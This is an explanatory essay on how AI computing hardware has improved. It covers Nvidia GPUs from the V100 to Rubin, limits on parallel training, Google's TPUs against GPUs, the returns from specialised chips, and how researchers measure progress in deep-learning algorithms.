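The largest gain came from representing numbers with fewer bits. A multiplier circuit combines every bit of one number with every bit of the other, so its size grows roughly with the square of their length. An 8-bit multiplier is therefore about a sixteenth the size of a 32-bit one. Energy use falls about as much. By Dally's figures, an 8-bit multiplication takes 0.2 picojoules, about an eighteenth of what a 32-bit one takes.

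Comparing number formats on a single chip shows a smaller gain than Dally's factor of 16. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* gives the rule of thumb that halving the precision doubles the speed, which would make 8-bit arithmetic only four times as fast as 32-bit. One reason is that a chip also has to move numbers around, and halving their length only halves the amount of data to move. Dally's figure therefore depends on how he divides the total gain among its causes, and someone else could reasonably attribute more of it to the other causes.

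A number can't have fewer than one bit, so after 4 bits at most two halvings remain, worth about fourfold by the rule of thumb, and even those may not be achievable. A 4-bit integer can represent 1 and 2 but nothing between them, so rounding 1.5 either way causes an error of 33 percent. Dally suggests storing the logarithm of each number instead, which spaces the available values more evenly in percentage terms and cuts the largest error to 9 percent. Multiplying two numbers then only requires adding their logarithms, but adding the numbers themselves becomes harder. Another technique gives each group of 16 to 64 numbers its own scale, so that the few available values cover the range where those numbers lie. Both techniques make 4 bits more useful, but they don't show that a network could work with one. Epoch AI sees little or no room for common formats to shrink further.

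Instructions that do more arithmetic save energy because each instruction has a fixed energy overhead. Before a GPU calculates anything, it has to fetch and decode the instruction and fetch the numbers, which takes about 30 picojoules by Dally's estimate. Multiplying two 16-bit numbers and adding the result to a third takes only 1.5 picojoules, so 95 percent of the energy goes to overhead. Nvidia therefore added tensor cores, circuits that multiply two small matrices with a single instruction. The arithmetic for one 8-bit matrix instruction takes 160 picojoules, so the same 30 picojoules of overhead is only 16 percent of the total. Little of this gain is left, because removing all the remaining overhead would let the chip do only about 1.2 times as much arithmetic with the same energy.

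Manufacturing contributed only a 2.5-fold gain, although Nvidia moved from a 28-nanometre to a 5-nanometre process. That figure probably understates manufacturing's contribution, because tensor cores use transistors that the better processes supplied. Manufacturing can still improve, but transistor density is growing more slowly than it did in the decade Dally describes.

Most users did not get the gain from skipping zeros. A network often works almost as well after engineers set many of its smallest weights to zero, and a chip can then save work by skipping those weights. Since the A100 of 2020, Nvidia's chips have been able to skip two weights in every group of four if a programmer has set those two to zero. This doubled the speed that Nvidia could advertise. But Chu, Patel and Nishball (2026) report in *Vera Rubin* that programmers largely ignored the feature because the rigid pattern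 made networks less accurate. For most users, then, the 1,000-fold gain was closer to 500-fold.

Nvidia's 2026 GPU, Rubin, instead detects zeros in the data as they pass through and skips them automatically. With this feature, Nvidia advertises 50,000 trillion operations per second for inference, but the chip performs 35,000 trillion if the data contain no zeros. Chu and colleagues expect more people to benefit this time, but many engineers who would use the feature doubt it will work well.

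The B200's extra factor of two comes from joining two chips, each as large as a lithography machine can print, so that they work as one GPU. Nvidia can join more chips, but each one adds to the manufacturing cost and power use. According to Dally, the B200 is 5,000 times as fast as the K20X and 1,250 times as energy-efficient, which implies that the power draw of a GPU rose about fourfold.

Dally expects better number formats, better use of zeros and less data movement to bring another tenfold gain in efficiency. As support, he describes an experimental chip that performs 95.6 trillion operations per second per watt, compared with 9 trillion for the H100. But the experimental chip covers only 0.153 square millimetres, and it reached this figure at the lowest voltage in its range, where chips run slowly. It also used 4-bit numbers, with half the values in one input equal to zero, while the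 H100 figure is for 8-bit numbers. Part of the tenfold difference would therefore disappear in a commercial chip.

When Nvidia promoted Huang's law in 2023, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Outlines Jensen 'Huang's Law' of Computing* questioned whether a law could rest on something as unpredictable as human ingenuity. Moore's law also depended on ingenuity, but chipmakers could shrink transistors repeatedly, while GPU designers can remove a given instruction overhead only once.

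### Five generations at the same precision

The table compares Nvidia's main data-centre GPUs since 2017. A PFLOPS is 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. The 16-bit speeds exclude any speedup from skipping multiplications by zero. Most of these chips have no list price, so the prices are estimates based on Epoch AI's price-performance series. Power is the most the chip is designed to draw, and the ranges cover different versions or settings.

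| GPU and generation | 16-bit speed (PFLOPS) | Headline speed (PFLOPS) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Power (watts) | Estimated price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100, Volta, 2017 | 0.125 | 0.125 (16-bit) | 0.9 | 300 | no estimate |
| A100, Ampere, 2020 | 0.31 | 1.25 (8-bit, skipping zeros) | 2.0 | 400 | $12,000 |
| H100, Hopper, 2022 | 1.0 | 4 (8-bit, skipping zeros) | 3.4 | 700 | $30,000 |
| B200, Blackwell, 2024 | 2.5 | 20 (4-bit, skipping zeros) | 8 | 1,000–1,400 | $37,000 |
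| Rubin, 2026 | 4 | 50 (4-bit, skipping zeros) | 19.2 | 1,800–2,300 | no estimate |

Memory bandwidth is how much data the chip can read from its memory per second. The Rubin figure is from Nvidia's current specifications. Wccftech reported that Nvidia promised 22 terabytes per second when it first announced the chip's full specifications. Chu and colleagues had predicted that memory makers would struggle to reach that speed and that early chips would get closer to 20.

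| Step | Headline gain | Gain at 16 bits |
|---|---|---|
| V100 to A100 | 10× | 2.5× |
| A100 to H100 | 3.2× | 3.2× |
| H100 to B200 | 5× | 2.5× |
| B200 to Rubin | 2.5× | 1.6× |
| V100 to Rubin | 400× | 32× |

The headline speed rose faster than the 16-bit speed at every step except from the A100 to the H100. Over the whole period, the headline gain is 12.5 times the 16-bit gain. Going from 16 bits to 4 explains a factor of 4 by the rule of thumb, and skipping zeros on Rubin explains a factor of 1.4. The remaining factor of 2.2 comes from a design choice. According to Chu and colleagues, Nvidia doubled the width of Rubin's tensor cores for 4-bit and 8-bit numbers but not for 16-bit numbers, because it expects most AI work to move to the shorter formats.

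Rubin's gain over the H100 is larger at 8 bits than at 16. At 8 bits, again without skipping zeros, the H100 reaches 2 PFLOPS and Rubin 17.5, an 8.75-fold gain in four years, or a doubling every 15 months. Developers who already trained with 8-bit numbers on the H100 can use all of that gain, while those who still need 16 bits get a fourfold gain, or a doubling every two years.

Much of the 16-bit gain also came from larger chips that use more power. Rubin has 60 percent more transistors than Blackwell and is 60 percent faster at 16-bit operations, so speed per transistor has not improved. Rubin draws up to 7.7 times as much power as the V100, so 16-bit speed per watt rose only 4.2-fold in nine years. At full power, Rubin performs 1.7 trillion 16-bit operations per second per watt, compared with 1.8 to 2.5 trillion for Blackwell, depending on the version. Buyers can limit Rubin to 1,800 watts,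 which improves its efficiency and reduces its speed relatively little.

Memory bandwidth rose 21-fold, less than arithmetic speed in any number format. To keep its arithmetic units busy, a V100 had to perform about 280 operations for each 16-bit number it read from memory, while Rubin has to perform about 900 for each 4-bit number. Training usually reuses each weight enough to do this, because it applies the weight to many words. A chatbot that writes one word at a time for a few users has to read the weights it needs again for each word and reuses them very little, so faster arithmetic hardly speeds it up.

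### Trends across many chips, and tests on real work

A wider sample of chips shows similar growth. Rahman (2024), in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, found that 16-bit speed grew by 36 percent a year. According to Epoch AI's November 2026 overview, raw machine-learning performance per chip has grown about 1.6-fold a year since 2015, doubling every 18 months. Neither figure comes with an error range.

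Epoch AI measured price-performance growth of 49 percent a year from 2023 to 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36 to 66 percent, equivalent to a doubling time between 1.4 and 2.3 years. To compare chips fairly, Epoch AI multiplies each chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each operation, so switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers counts as an improvement only if the speed more than doubles. Price-performance rose by only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Blackwell. A longer comparison is less affected by such short-term swings. The GB300, a later Blackwell chip, costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 of 2016 after inflation but delivers about 37 times as much computing per dollar, which is a doubling every 21 months.

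Epoch AI's estimates of how fast energy efficiency is improving are inconsistent. *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives a doubling time of two years, which fits growth of 40 percent a year. The 2026 overview repeats the 40 percent but gives a doubling time of 2.7 years, which would mean growth of only 29 percent. The overview also says that the B200 does about three times as much computing per watt as the A100, released four years earlier. That is a doubling every 2.5 years, and the table's figures for the V100 and H100 give a doubling every 2.8 years. The slower estimate therefore seems to fit Nvidia's chips better. A chip's efficiency also doesn't account for the power used by the rest of the server. Eight H100s draw 5.6 kilowatts, but Dally gives 11.3 kilowatts for the server that contains them.

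All these trends use the peak speeds on manufacturers' data sheets. MLPerf Training, a set of public benchmarks, instead measures how long a system takes to train a network to a fixed accuracy. In the round of late 2022, according to Dally, the H100 trained networks up to 6.7 times as fast as the A100 had in its first entry 2.5 years earlier. Over the same period, better software alone made the A100 up to 2.5 times as fast. If both figures apply to the same network, the new chip accounts for a speedup of about 2.7 times, a little less than the 3.2-fold rise in peak speed. These are Nvidia's best results among eight tests, and they are four years old, but they show that most of an increase in peak speed can carry over to real training.

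Peak speed can understate progress in inference. Epoch AI's *AI chips* describes a new index that also includes memory and the links between chips. By this measure, the world's capacity to run AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks in many steps) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Both figures include growth in the number of chips, so memory and links account for the ratio between them, about 1.8-fold. Over several generations, 8-bit speed rose faster than bandwidth, so capacity can grow a lot in a year when memory and links catch up, even if arithmetic speed rises little.

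### Making many chips work as one

The largest models don't fit on one GPU. In 2023 Dally estimated that one copy of the weights of GPT-4, OpenAI's language model, took up 20 GPUs. Engineers divide the work in three ways, and usually combine all three. With tensor parallelism, several GPUs split the calculations within each layer. With pipeline parallelism, each GPU holds different layers and passes its results to the next. With data parallelism, separate groups of GPUs each hold a complete copy of the model, train it on different text, and average their gradients before updating the weights.

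Tensor parallelism requires GPUs to exchange results in every layer, so it needs very fast links. Nvidia used to provide these mainly within a server of eight GPUs. It now sells whole racks in which 72 GPUs share them, and Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* describes the Rubin version as behaving like a single accelerator. Nvidia gives each GPU 3 terabytes per second of bandwidth within the rack and 0.45 to the network outside. The whole rack performs 288 PFLOPS at 16-bit precision and 2,520 at 4-bit precision.

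Nvidia projects that Rubin racks can train a mixture-of-experts model with 10 trillion weights using a quarter as many GPUs as Blackwell racks. Such a model uses only some of its weights for each word. The fourfold saving is larger than the 3.5-fold rise in 4-bit speed, so it would have to come partly from faster memory and links. Nobody has yet confirmed the projection by training a model of that size.

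A simple calculation shows why the size of these groups matters. Suppose a developer trains a model with N weights on n GPUs and changes the weights after every batch of B words. By the rule of six FLOP per weight per word, each batch needs 6NB FLOP. If each GPU performs s FLOP per second, the arithmetic takes:

6NB / (n × s)

Suppose also that m GPUs share one copy of the model, so that each is responsible for N/m gradients. Each gradient takes two bytes, and a common method of averaging sends each one about twice. If a GPU's network link carries w bytes per second, the exchange takes:

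4N / (m × w)

The two times are equal when:

n = 1.5 × m × B × w / s

The size of the model cancels out. For an H100 that reaches 40 percent of its peak, s is 4 × 10¹⁴. With a network link of 50 gigabytes per second and batches of four million words, the exchange takes as long as the arithmetic at 6,000 GPUs in groups of 8, or at 54,000 in groups of 72. Engineers can hide much of the delay by sending some gradients while the GPUs calculate others, but beyond those sizes the network becomes the bottleneck. They can also use larger batches, but extra words eventually do little to improve the estimate of which way to move the weights.

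The calculation casts doubt on some comparisons between supercomputers. Epoch AI finds that the computing performance of the leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5-fold a year from 2019. As an example, it estimates that the two-week training run of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, would take under two hours on xAI's Colossus. That may be right for the arithmetic alone, but with batches of four million words, each GPU in a cluster of 100,000 would have only 40 words to process before the next exchange of data. A large cluster is much better at training a larger model in the same time than at training an old one in a few hours.

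Chips also spend time waiting for memory and for each other. In 2023 Asterisk estimated that developers reached 30 to 75 percent of peak speed in practice, and at best about 60 percent on the A100. The share tends to fall as developers add GPUs, because sending data between them takes up more of the time.

### Amdahl's law and the largest possible training run

Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, gives the most that parallel work can achieve. If a fraction f of a job can't be split, and n chips share the rest perfectly, the job runs faster by a factor of:

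1 / (f + (1 − f) / n)

If 1 percent of a job can't be split, 100 chips make it 1 / (0.01 + 0.0099), or about 50, times as fast. With 1,000 chips it is 91 times as fast, and with 10,000 it is 99. As the number of chips grows, the second term shrinks towards zero and the speedup approaches 1/0.01, so no number of chips can make the job more than 100 times as fast. To get half of the ideal speedup from 100,000 chips, the part that can't be split would have to be only about a thousandth of a percent of the job.

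The same formula applies within a chip. Asterisk estimated in 2023 that, for efficient models, a GPU spends 40 percent of its time waiting for memory. In that case, making arithmetic five times as fast would make training only 1.9 times as fast, and infinitely fast arithmetic would make it 2.5 times as fast.

Developers raise Amdahl's limit on speedup by running larger jobs. A job with one hour of work that can't be split across chips and 99 hours that can will run at most 100 times faster. If a larger model increases the 99 hours to 9,900 and leaves the one hour unchanged, the limit rises to about 9,900 times.

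Some waiting always remains, because each layer needs the results of the one before and each change to the weights builds on the last. For every batch, the calculation goes through the network once forwards and once backwards. If the network has 100 layers and the GPUs wait 10 microseconds for messages at each layer on each pass, a batch takes at least two milliseconds. A run of four million batches then takes at least about 2.2 hours, however many GPUs are used. For runs that last months, these delays matter much less than how much data the links can carry.

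Asterisk published a much stricter estimate in 2023. It assumed that memory bandwidth would keep growing 30-fold every 20 years and that developers would accept at most a doubling of the time spent on memory. Training compute could then grow only threefold by 2030 and 17-fold by 2040. Since frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year, developers probably passed the 2030 limit within a year. The estimate relied on the history of ordinary memory, but the bandwidth of Nvidia's GPUs rose 5.6-fold in four years, from the H100 to Rubin. It also gave too little weight to the memory that comes with each added GPU, which can be read in parallel with the rest.

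For now, the largest data centre gives a more useful ceiling. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts the capacity of SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, in Memphis, at the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s. A 100-day run using all of it at 40 percent of peak 16-bit speed would reach about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Meta's Hyperion, which Epoch AI expects to have the capacity of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028, would raise that to about 1.3 × 10²⁸. These totals assume that the network doesn't slow the run down. By the formula for exchanging gradients, keeping 1.5 million actual H100s busy in groups of 72 would require either batches of about 110 million words or much faster links.

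## How much more do chips designed only for AI deliver?

Google's first chip for neural networks, which it began using in 2015, ran the company's own AI tasks about 15 times as fast as an Nvidia GPU of the time and 29 times as fast as an Intel processor. But designers get most of this kind of gain only once, when they first move a task to specialised hardware. GPU makers have since adopted many of the same techniques, and Google's chips have improved at about the same pace as GPUs.

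Jim Keller said in a 2020 interview with Lex Fridman that, for the same amount of silicon, a GPU delivers about 5 times the performance of a good general-purpose processor, and an AI accelerator delivers 2 to 5 times the performance of a GPU. An accelerator would then be about 10 to 25 times as fast as the general-purpose processor. Keller, who had worked on Tesla's self-driving computer, gave these figures as a rule of thumb from experience and cited no measurements.

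The factor of 5 comes from parallelism that a GPU doesn't have to detect. A general-purpose processor has to find the steps of a program that can run at the same time, so it reads about 500 instructions ahead and checks which ones depend on each other. Roughly every sixth instruction is a branch, where the program can go one of two ways, and the processor has to predict dozens of these correctly. According to Keller, predicting 85 percent of branches correctly took about a thousand bits of memory, while predicting 99 percent takes tens of millions. A GPU can do without most of this because the programmer specifies from the start that a million pixels can be processed in any order.

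The further factor of 2 to 5 comes from knowing in advance which arithmetic the chip will do. If a chip will only multiply 8-bit numbers and add the products into 32-bit totals, its designer can leave out the circuits for other arithmetic.

### How a systolic array works

Google calls its chips for neural networks Tensor Processing Units, or TPUs. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) traces the first one to a 2013 forecast that Google would have to double its data centres if people used voice search for three minutes a day. Google's engineers designed, built and deployed the chip in 15 months, and intended it only for running networks that Google had already trained.

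Most of the chip's arithmetic happens in a systolic array, a grid of small circuits that pass numbers to their neighbours in step. Each circuit holds one weight. The small layer from the GPU example has inputs 4, 5 and 1, and weights of 2, 1 and 0 for the first output and 1, 3 and 2 for the second. It needs an array with three rows and two columns, where each column holds the weights for one output. Inputs move from left to right, each row starting one step after the row above, and running totals move down.

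| Step | First column | Second column |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4×2 = 8 | waiting |
| 2 | 8 + 5×1 = 13 | 4×1 = 4 |
| 3 | 13 + 1×0 = 13 | 4 + 5×3 = 19 |
| 4 | free for new inputs | 19 + 1×2 = 21 |

The first TPU had a grid of 65,536 circuits, arranged in 256 rows and 256 columns. It read each input from memory once and used it in every column, so each input took part in 256 multiplications. This saved much of the energy that reading from memory takes. Each circuit did a multiplication and an addition 700 million times a second, so the grid could perform 92 trillion operations per second.

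The array also needs very few instructions. A single 12-byte instruction can multiply a block of weights by 200 sets of inputs, which takes 13 million multiplications. Control circuits therefore took up only 2 percent of the chip. Using 8-bit whole numbers saved more space, since adding two of them takes about 1/38 of the area needed to add two 16-bit numbers with fractional parts.

### The first TPU against the chips of 2015

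Jouppi and colleagues compared the TPU with an 18-core Intel Haswell processor and one of the two chips on Nvidia's K80 card. They tested the chips on six neural networks that represented 95 percent of the work on Google's TPUs.

| | Intel Haswell | Nvidia K80 | TPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing process | 22 nm | 28 nm | 28 nm |
| Chip area (mm²) | 662 | 561 | at most 331 |
| Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | 51 | 160 | 34 |
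| Power when busy (watts) | 145 | 98 | 40 |
| Relative speed, each network counted equally | 1 | 1.1 | 14.5 |
| Relative speed, weighted by Google's use | 1 | 1.9 | 29.2 |

The TPU's lead over the K80 ranged from nothing on one network to 60-fold on another. Slow memory often held it back. On one network, the TPU used each weight for 200 examples after reading it, and counting a multiplication and an addition as two operations, the most it could do was:

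34 × 10⁹ × 200 × 2 = 13.6 × 10¹² operations per second

The TPU reached 12.3 trillion operations per second, close to this ceiling but only 13 percent of its peak. It had to use each weight about 1,350 times to reach the peak. One convolutional network, a type that applies the same few weights all over an image or a game board, used each weight 2,888 times and ran at 86 trillion operations per second. The engineers calculated that the TPU would have been about three times as fast overall with the K80's type of memory.

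Google compared the energy use of whole servers. With the host computer's power excluded, the TPU did 25 to 29 times as much work per watt as the K80 and 41 to 83 times as much as the Intel processor.

The Intel figures need a large correction because Google ran most of the networks on that processor with floating-point numbers. When it tried 8-bit arithmetic on one network, the processor became about 3.5 times as fast. If all six networks sped up as much, the TPU's lead per watt would fall to between 12 and 24 times. Google also switched off the K80's faster mode, but this matters less because that mode made one network 1.4 times as fast while using 1.3 times the power.

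A limit on response times also favored the TPU. One application had to answer 99 percent of requests within 7 milliseconds, which forced the other chips to process requests in small groups, at around 40 percent of their highest throughput. The TPU reached 80 percent of its own. Google did have to meet this limit, but a company that processes images overnight would have seen a smaller gap. All but one of the paper's authors had also worked on the TPU.

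Keller's overall estimate of 10 to 25 is close to these results, but his split between GPUs and AI chips is not. The TPU was at most half the size of the Intel chip, so for the same area of silicon it was at least 29 to 58 times as fast, or about 8 to 17 times after the correction for 8-bit arithmetic. The K80's gain over the Intel chip was much less than Keller's factor of 5, and the TPU's gain over the K80 was far more than his factor of 2 to 5. The K80 had no fast 8-bit arithmetic and was slowed by the response-time limit.

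Much of the TPU's lead over GPUs soon disappeared. Nvidia's P40, which arrived too late for the comparison, could perform 47 trillion 8-bit operations per second, about half the TPU's peak. But its design power was 250 watts, compared with 75 for the TPU, so the TPU still had 6.5 times the peak speed per watt, despite its older manufacturing process. A year later Nvidia added tensor cores to its GPUs.

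FPGAs, chips that a buyer can reconfigure after manufacture, sacrifice speed for that flexibility. Microsoft's Catapult used them to run convolutional networks 2.3 times as fast as a server with two processors. Jouppi and colleagues report that one TPU ran at 40 to 70 times the speed of a somewhat faster server, though they call the comparison "apples versus oranges". The TPU had 17 times as many multipliers as Catapult's FPGA, and they ran at 3.5 times the clock speed but handled shorter numbers.

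### From the first TPU to the eighth generation

Google designed its second TPU for training and then roughly alternated between training and inference (running models), as ServeTheHome reports. In April 2026, Google announced the TPU 8t for training and the TPU 8i for inference. Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* lists two later additions, one for models that handle very long texts.

A TPU 8t performs 12.6 PFLOPS with 4-bit numbers, 137 times the first TPU's speed with 8-bit numbers. As a rule of thumb, halving the precision doubles the speed, so the TPU 8t would reach about 6.3 PFLOPS with 8-bit numbers. That is a 68-fold gain in 11 years, or a doubling every 22 months. The 16-bit speed of Nvidia's GPUs has doubled at the same rate since 2017. The comparison is rough, partly because the first TPU used whole numbers and the new one uses floating-point, but it provides no evidence that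 specialised chips improve faster than GPUs.

Memory bandwidth rose about 190-fold between the first TPU and the TPU 8t, to 6.5 terabytes per second. To run at full speed, the first TPU had to perform about 2,700 operations for each 8-bit number it read from memory, while the TPU 8t has to perform about 970 for each 4-bit number, nearly the same as Nvidia's Rubin.

ServeTheHome also reports, from the 2026 Hot Chips conference, that Google has raised TPU performance a million-fold. This probably compares a whole system with one early card, since a single chip has improved far less. Google connects up to 9,600 TPU 8t chips into one system, and together they are about 1.3 million times as fast as the first TPU.

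Google claims smaller gains for its latest chips. It says the TPU 8t trains models 2.8 times as fast as Ironwood, the previous generation, and SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Google claims twice the performance per watt for both new chips. Google's *Our eighth generation TPUs* promises 80 percent better performance per dollar for the TPU 8i. SiliconANGLE describes this as a target for quick responses, especially from very large mixture-of-experts models. None of these figures comes from an independent test, and all of them compare one TPU with another, so they can't be used to check Keller's factor of 2 to 5 over GPUs.

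The Rubin GPU now has a higher peak speed than Google's TPU 8t. It performs 35 PFLOPS with 4-bit numbers when it can't skip any zeros, 2.8 times as much as the TPU. But Rubin draws up to 2,300 watts, so the TPU would be more energy-efficient at peak if it drew less than about 830. Specialisation may still save power or money.

Some of the newest improvements don't show up in peak speed. Gupta and Mugazambi (2026) argue in *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* that as models become mixtures of experts, hardware has to do more than add FLOP per second, because such models send data between many chips. According to Google, the TPU 8i connects 1,152 chips in a new pattern that more than halves the maximum number of links a message must cross, and a dedicated circuit cuts delays in joint operations by a factor of up to five.

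### Does specialisation pay only once?

Custom chips have long been faster than ordinary processors, but their lead hasn't grown much. Jouppi and colleagues describe a custom speech-recognition chip from 1995 that ran neural networks 25 times as fast as a workstation of its day. Twenty years later, after both kinds of chip had improved enormously, the first TPU was 29 times as fast as an Intel processor.

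Fuchs and Wentzlaff (2019), in *The Accelerator Wall*, tried to measure how much of an accelerator's progress comes from its design. They collected the data sheets of 1,612 processors and 1,001 GPUs and used them to model how much computing a chip should deliver, given its area, manufacturing process, clock speed and power. They then divided the measured gain by the gain the model predicts:

return on specialisation = measured gain / gain from better and more numerous transistors

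If a new chip is ten times as fast as an old one and its transistors account for a factor of five, the return on specialisation is the remaining factor of two.

Bitcoin mining is their clearest example. Miners compete to find an input for which a fixed function, SHA-256, gives a result that meets a target, and the best they can do is try inputs one after another. Between 2012 and 2016, mining ASICs became 510 times as fast per square millimetre. Better transistors account for a factor of 307 and better design for only the remaining 1.7, with no improvement from design in the last two years of that period.

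The big gain from design came earlier, when miners moved from ordinary processors to ASICs. Among the mining chips Fuchs and Wentzlaff studied, the best ASIC did about 600,000 times as much work per square millimetre as an ordinary processor and about 600 times as much as the weakest ASIC, so even the weakest ASIC did about 1,000 times as much as a processor. After that, miners had few design ideas left to exploit. *AsicBoost* (Hanke, 2016) describes a way to reorganise the calculation so that the chip needs fewer circuits, which lowered the cost of mining by about 20 percent.

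Other tasks followed a similar pattern, except for neural networks.

| Task and type of chip | Measured gain in speed | Return on specialisation | Further gain projected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin mining, ASICs | 510× | 1.7× | 2–20× |
| Video decoding, ASICs | 64× | below 1× for the fastest chips | 3–130× |
| Game graphics, GPUs | 4–6× | 0.95–1.4× | 1.4–2.5× |
| Image recognition with neural networks, FPGAs | 9–24× | up to 6× | 2.1–3.4× |

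The projections assume that transistors stop improving with the 5-nanometre generation. TSMC has since begun to manufacture 2-nanometre chips, so the limit is further away than Fuchs and Wentzlaff expected. However, by the more cautious estimate, transistor density has risen only about 1.7-fold.

Fuchs and Wentzlaff's measure also understates designers' contribution. More transistors make a chip faster only if designers find ways to use them, and Fuchs and Wentzlaff acknowledge that new architectures are needed just to keep the return constant as chips grow more complex. A return of 1 therefore means that designers kept pace with improvements in transistors, which is difficult in itself. It still supports the main conclusion, because designers who only keep pace will stop making progress when transistors stop improving.

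Adding more parallel circuits won't get around this. As the blog Computer Architecture Today points out, parallelism depends on having more transistors, and a chip can't run them all at once without overheating.

### Changing the network to suit the chip

Researchers can change the calculation inside a neural network to one that the chip runs faster, provided the answers stay good enough, whereas Bitcoin miners all have to compute the function set by Bitcoin's rules. Dally, Turakhia and Han note in *Domain-Specific Hardware Accelerators* that changing the calculation to suit the chip is often necessary. A typical change is to do more arithmetic to read less from memory.

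The speech-recognition chip of 1995 is an early example. Its 16-bit numbers were too short for training, so its users combined two of them to represent each number, which doubled the training time. They then changed the training method to update the weights once for every 32 to 1,000 examples, which saved more time than the longer numbers had added.

Neural networks in the Accelerator Wall data improved in the same way. Some of the FPGA designs used the Winograd transform, which reduces the number of multiplications in a small convolution. Such work helped raise the return on specialisation up to sixfold. But the data cover only about four years, and the fastest FPGAs made their final gains by using more of the chip. Fuchs and Wentzlaff expect the return to level off as the field matures.

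Joint redesign can bring a new gain each time someone finds a suitable change, but there is no guarantee that such changes will come at a steady rate. Shortening the numbers has been the most productive change so far, but few bits are left to remove, and most programmers ignored Nvidia's first scheme for skipping zeros. When a chip gets faster because researchers found a network that needs fewer multiplications, that gain is also progress in algorithms and should be counted only once.

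### When the algorithm changes

Keller worried that algorithms would change while engineers were still building an accelerator. He argued that a new algorithm might be so much better that its users "would have been better off on a GPU". How long a 2- to 5-fold lead lasts depends on how fast algorithms improve. If they became twice as efficient every eight months, for example, the lead would be equal to 8 to 19 months of progress. The first TPU took 15 months to design and deploy, which was quick. A chip that couldn't run the new algorithms could lose its whole advantage before it had been used much.

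The first TPU avoided this because it was designed for matrix multiplication rather than for one kind of network. Many other designers had focused on convolutional networks. Jouppi and colleagues found that all nine papers on neural-network hardware at the field's main conference in 2016 studied convolutional networks, although these made up only 5 percent of the work on Google's TPUs. The transformer, which appeared in 2017, also relies on matrix multiplication, so it suited chips like the TPU.

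*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) argues that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if other ideas are better. Hooker expects specialised chips to make this worse by speeding up research that fits them and making other research relatively more expensive.

In measurements, the first TPU performed 86 trillion operations per second on one convolutional network but only 2.8 trillion on a network that read text one step at a time. A rival to the convolutional network that used the chip as inefficiently as the text network would have needed to use about one-thirtieth as many operations to finish in the same time.

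*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) applies the warning to language models. Developers might keep improving transformers because current chips suit that design, and neglect methods such as text diffusion, which refines a whole passage in several steps. The risk is plausible, but nobody can measure it directly because the neglected methods have never had hardware designed for them.

Researchers can also influence chip design. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) advises them to develop algorithms for hardware that isn't yet widely available, which would give manufacturers a reason to build it. The paper acknowledges, though, that new tools usually reflect the ideas already in fashion. Google's latest TPUs, which it designed together with its Gemini models, reflect current ideas as well.

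The hardware lottery also makes progress in algorithms harder to measure. A method that needs a third as many operations looks three times as efficient, but if the chip performs those operations at a fifth of its usual speed, training takes 1.7 times as long.

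## How fast have deep-learning algorithms improved?

According to the three estimates with the longest records, better methods have cut the compute needed to train a network to a fixed standard by a factor of 1.7 to 2.7 a year. Efficiency has therefore doubled every 8 to 16 months, faster than Moore's law. Estimates for language models since 2023 run from 6-fold to 60-fold a year, but they include gains from better training data and extra stages of training as well as better algorithms. The error ranges are wide, and the data can't show whether the pace has been steady.

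### Compute-equivalent gain

If an old method needs 10²¹ FLOP to reach a given error and a new one needs 10²⁰, the new method's compute-equivalent gain is 10. If the new method came three years after the old one, efficiency grew 2.15-fold a year and doubled about every 11 months.

A developer who spends 10²¹ FLOP on the new method should also get a result that would have taken 10²² FLOP with the old one. Researchers call the 10²² FLOP effective compute. This assumes that the gain is 10 at both scales, which may not be true. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, therefore define the gain as a function of compute, f(C). The new method needs C / f(C) FLOP to match the old method's performance at C FLOP.

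Equal gains in accuracy don't represent equal progress, which is the problem with the simpler approach of plotting the best networks' accuracy over time. Hernandez and Brown point out in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) that going from 94.99 to 99.99 percent is much more impressive than going from 89 to 94. The first gain removes all but one in 500 of the errors, while the second removes fewer than half.

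Researchers can measure the gain in two ways. The first is to retrain old and new networks until they reach the same score, and count the FLOP each one took. This compares the methods directly, but it works only for scores the old network can reach, and it is expensive for large models. The second is to collect published results and fit a formula that predicts performance from compute, data and publication date, with the date standing in for all improvements in method. This approach can draw on hundreds of models, but developers adopted better methods and bigger budgets in the same years, so it is hard to separate their effects.

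Counting FLOP misses savings from cheaper hardware and better use of it, which can be large. Hernandez and Brown report that contestants in a public competition cut the cost of training an image classifier from $2,323 to $12.60, a factor of 184, while the compute needed for the same accuracy had fallen only tenfold.

### Image recognition from 2012 to 2019

Hernandez and Brown, both at OpenAI, retrained networks to match AlexNet, which set off the wave of interest in neural networks in 2012. AlexNet classifies photographs from ImageNet, a collection with 1.28 million labelled training images. In their version, the right label was among its first five guesses 79.1 percent of the time. They trained later networks, mostly from public code, until each one matched this accuracy. The compute for each was:

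FLOP per image × images per pass through the collection × number of passes

| Network | Saving from fewer passes | Saving in FLOP per pass | Total gain over AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet, 2014 | 11× | 0.38× | 4.3× |
| MobileNet, 2017 | 8.2× | 1.35× | 11× |
| ShuffleNet v2, 2018 | 4.5× | 5.5× | 25× |
| EfficientNet-b0, 2019 | 22× | 2.0× | 44× |

Between 2012 and 2019, the compute needed to train a neural network to AlexNet's accuracy fell 44-fold, which Hernandez and Brown describe as a doubling of efficiency every 16 months. Moore's law would have given an 11-fold gain over the same period. One early improvement, GoogLeNet, did 2.6 times as much arithmetic as AlexNet per pass through the training data but needed only an eleventh as many passes to reach the same accuracy.

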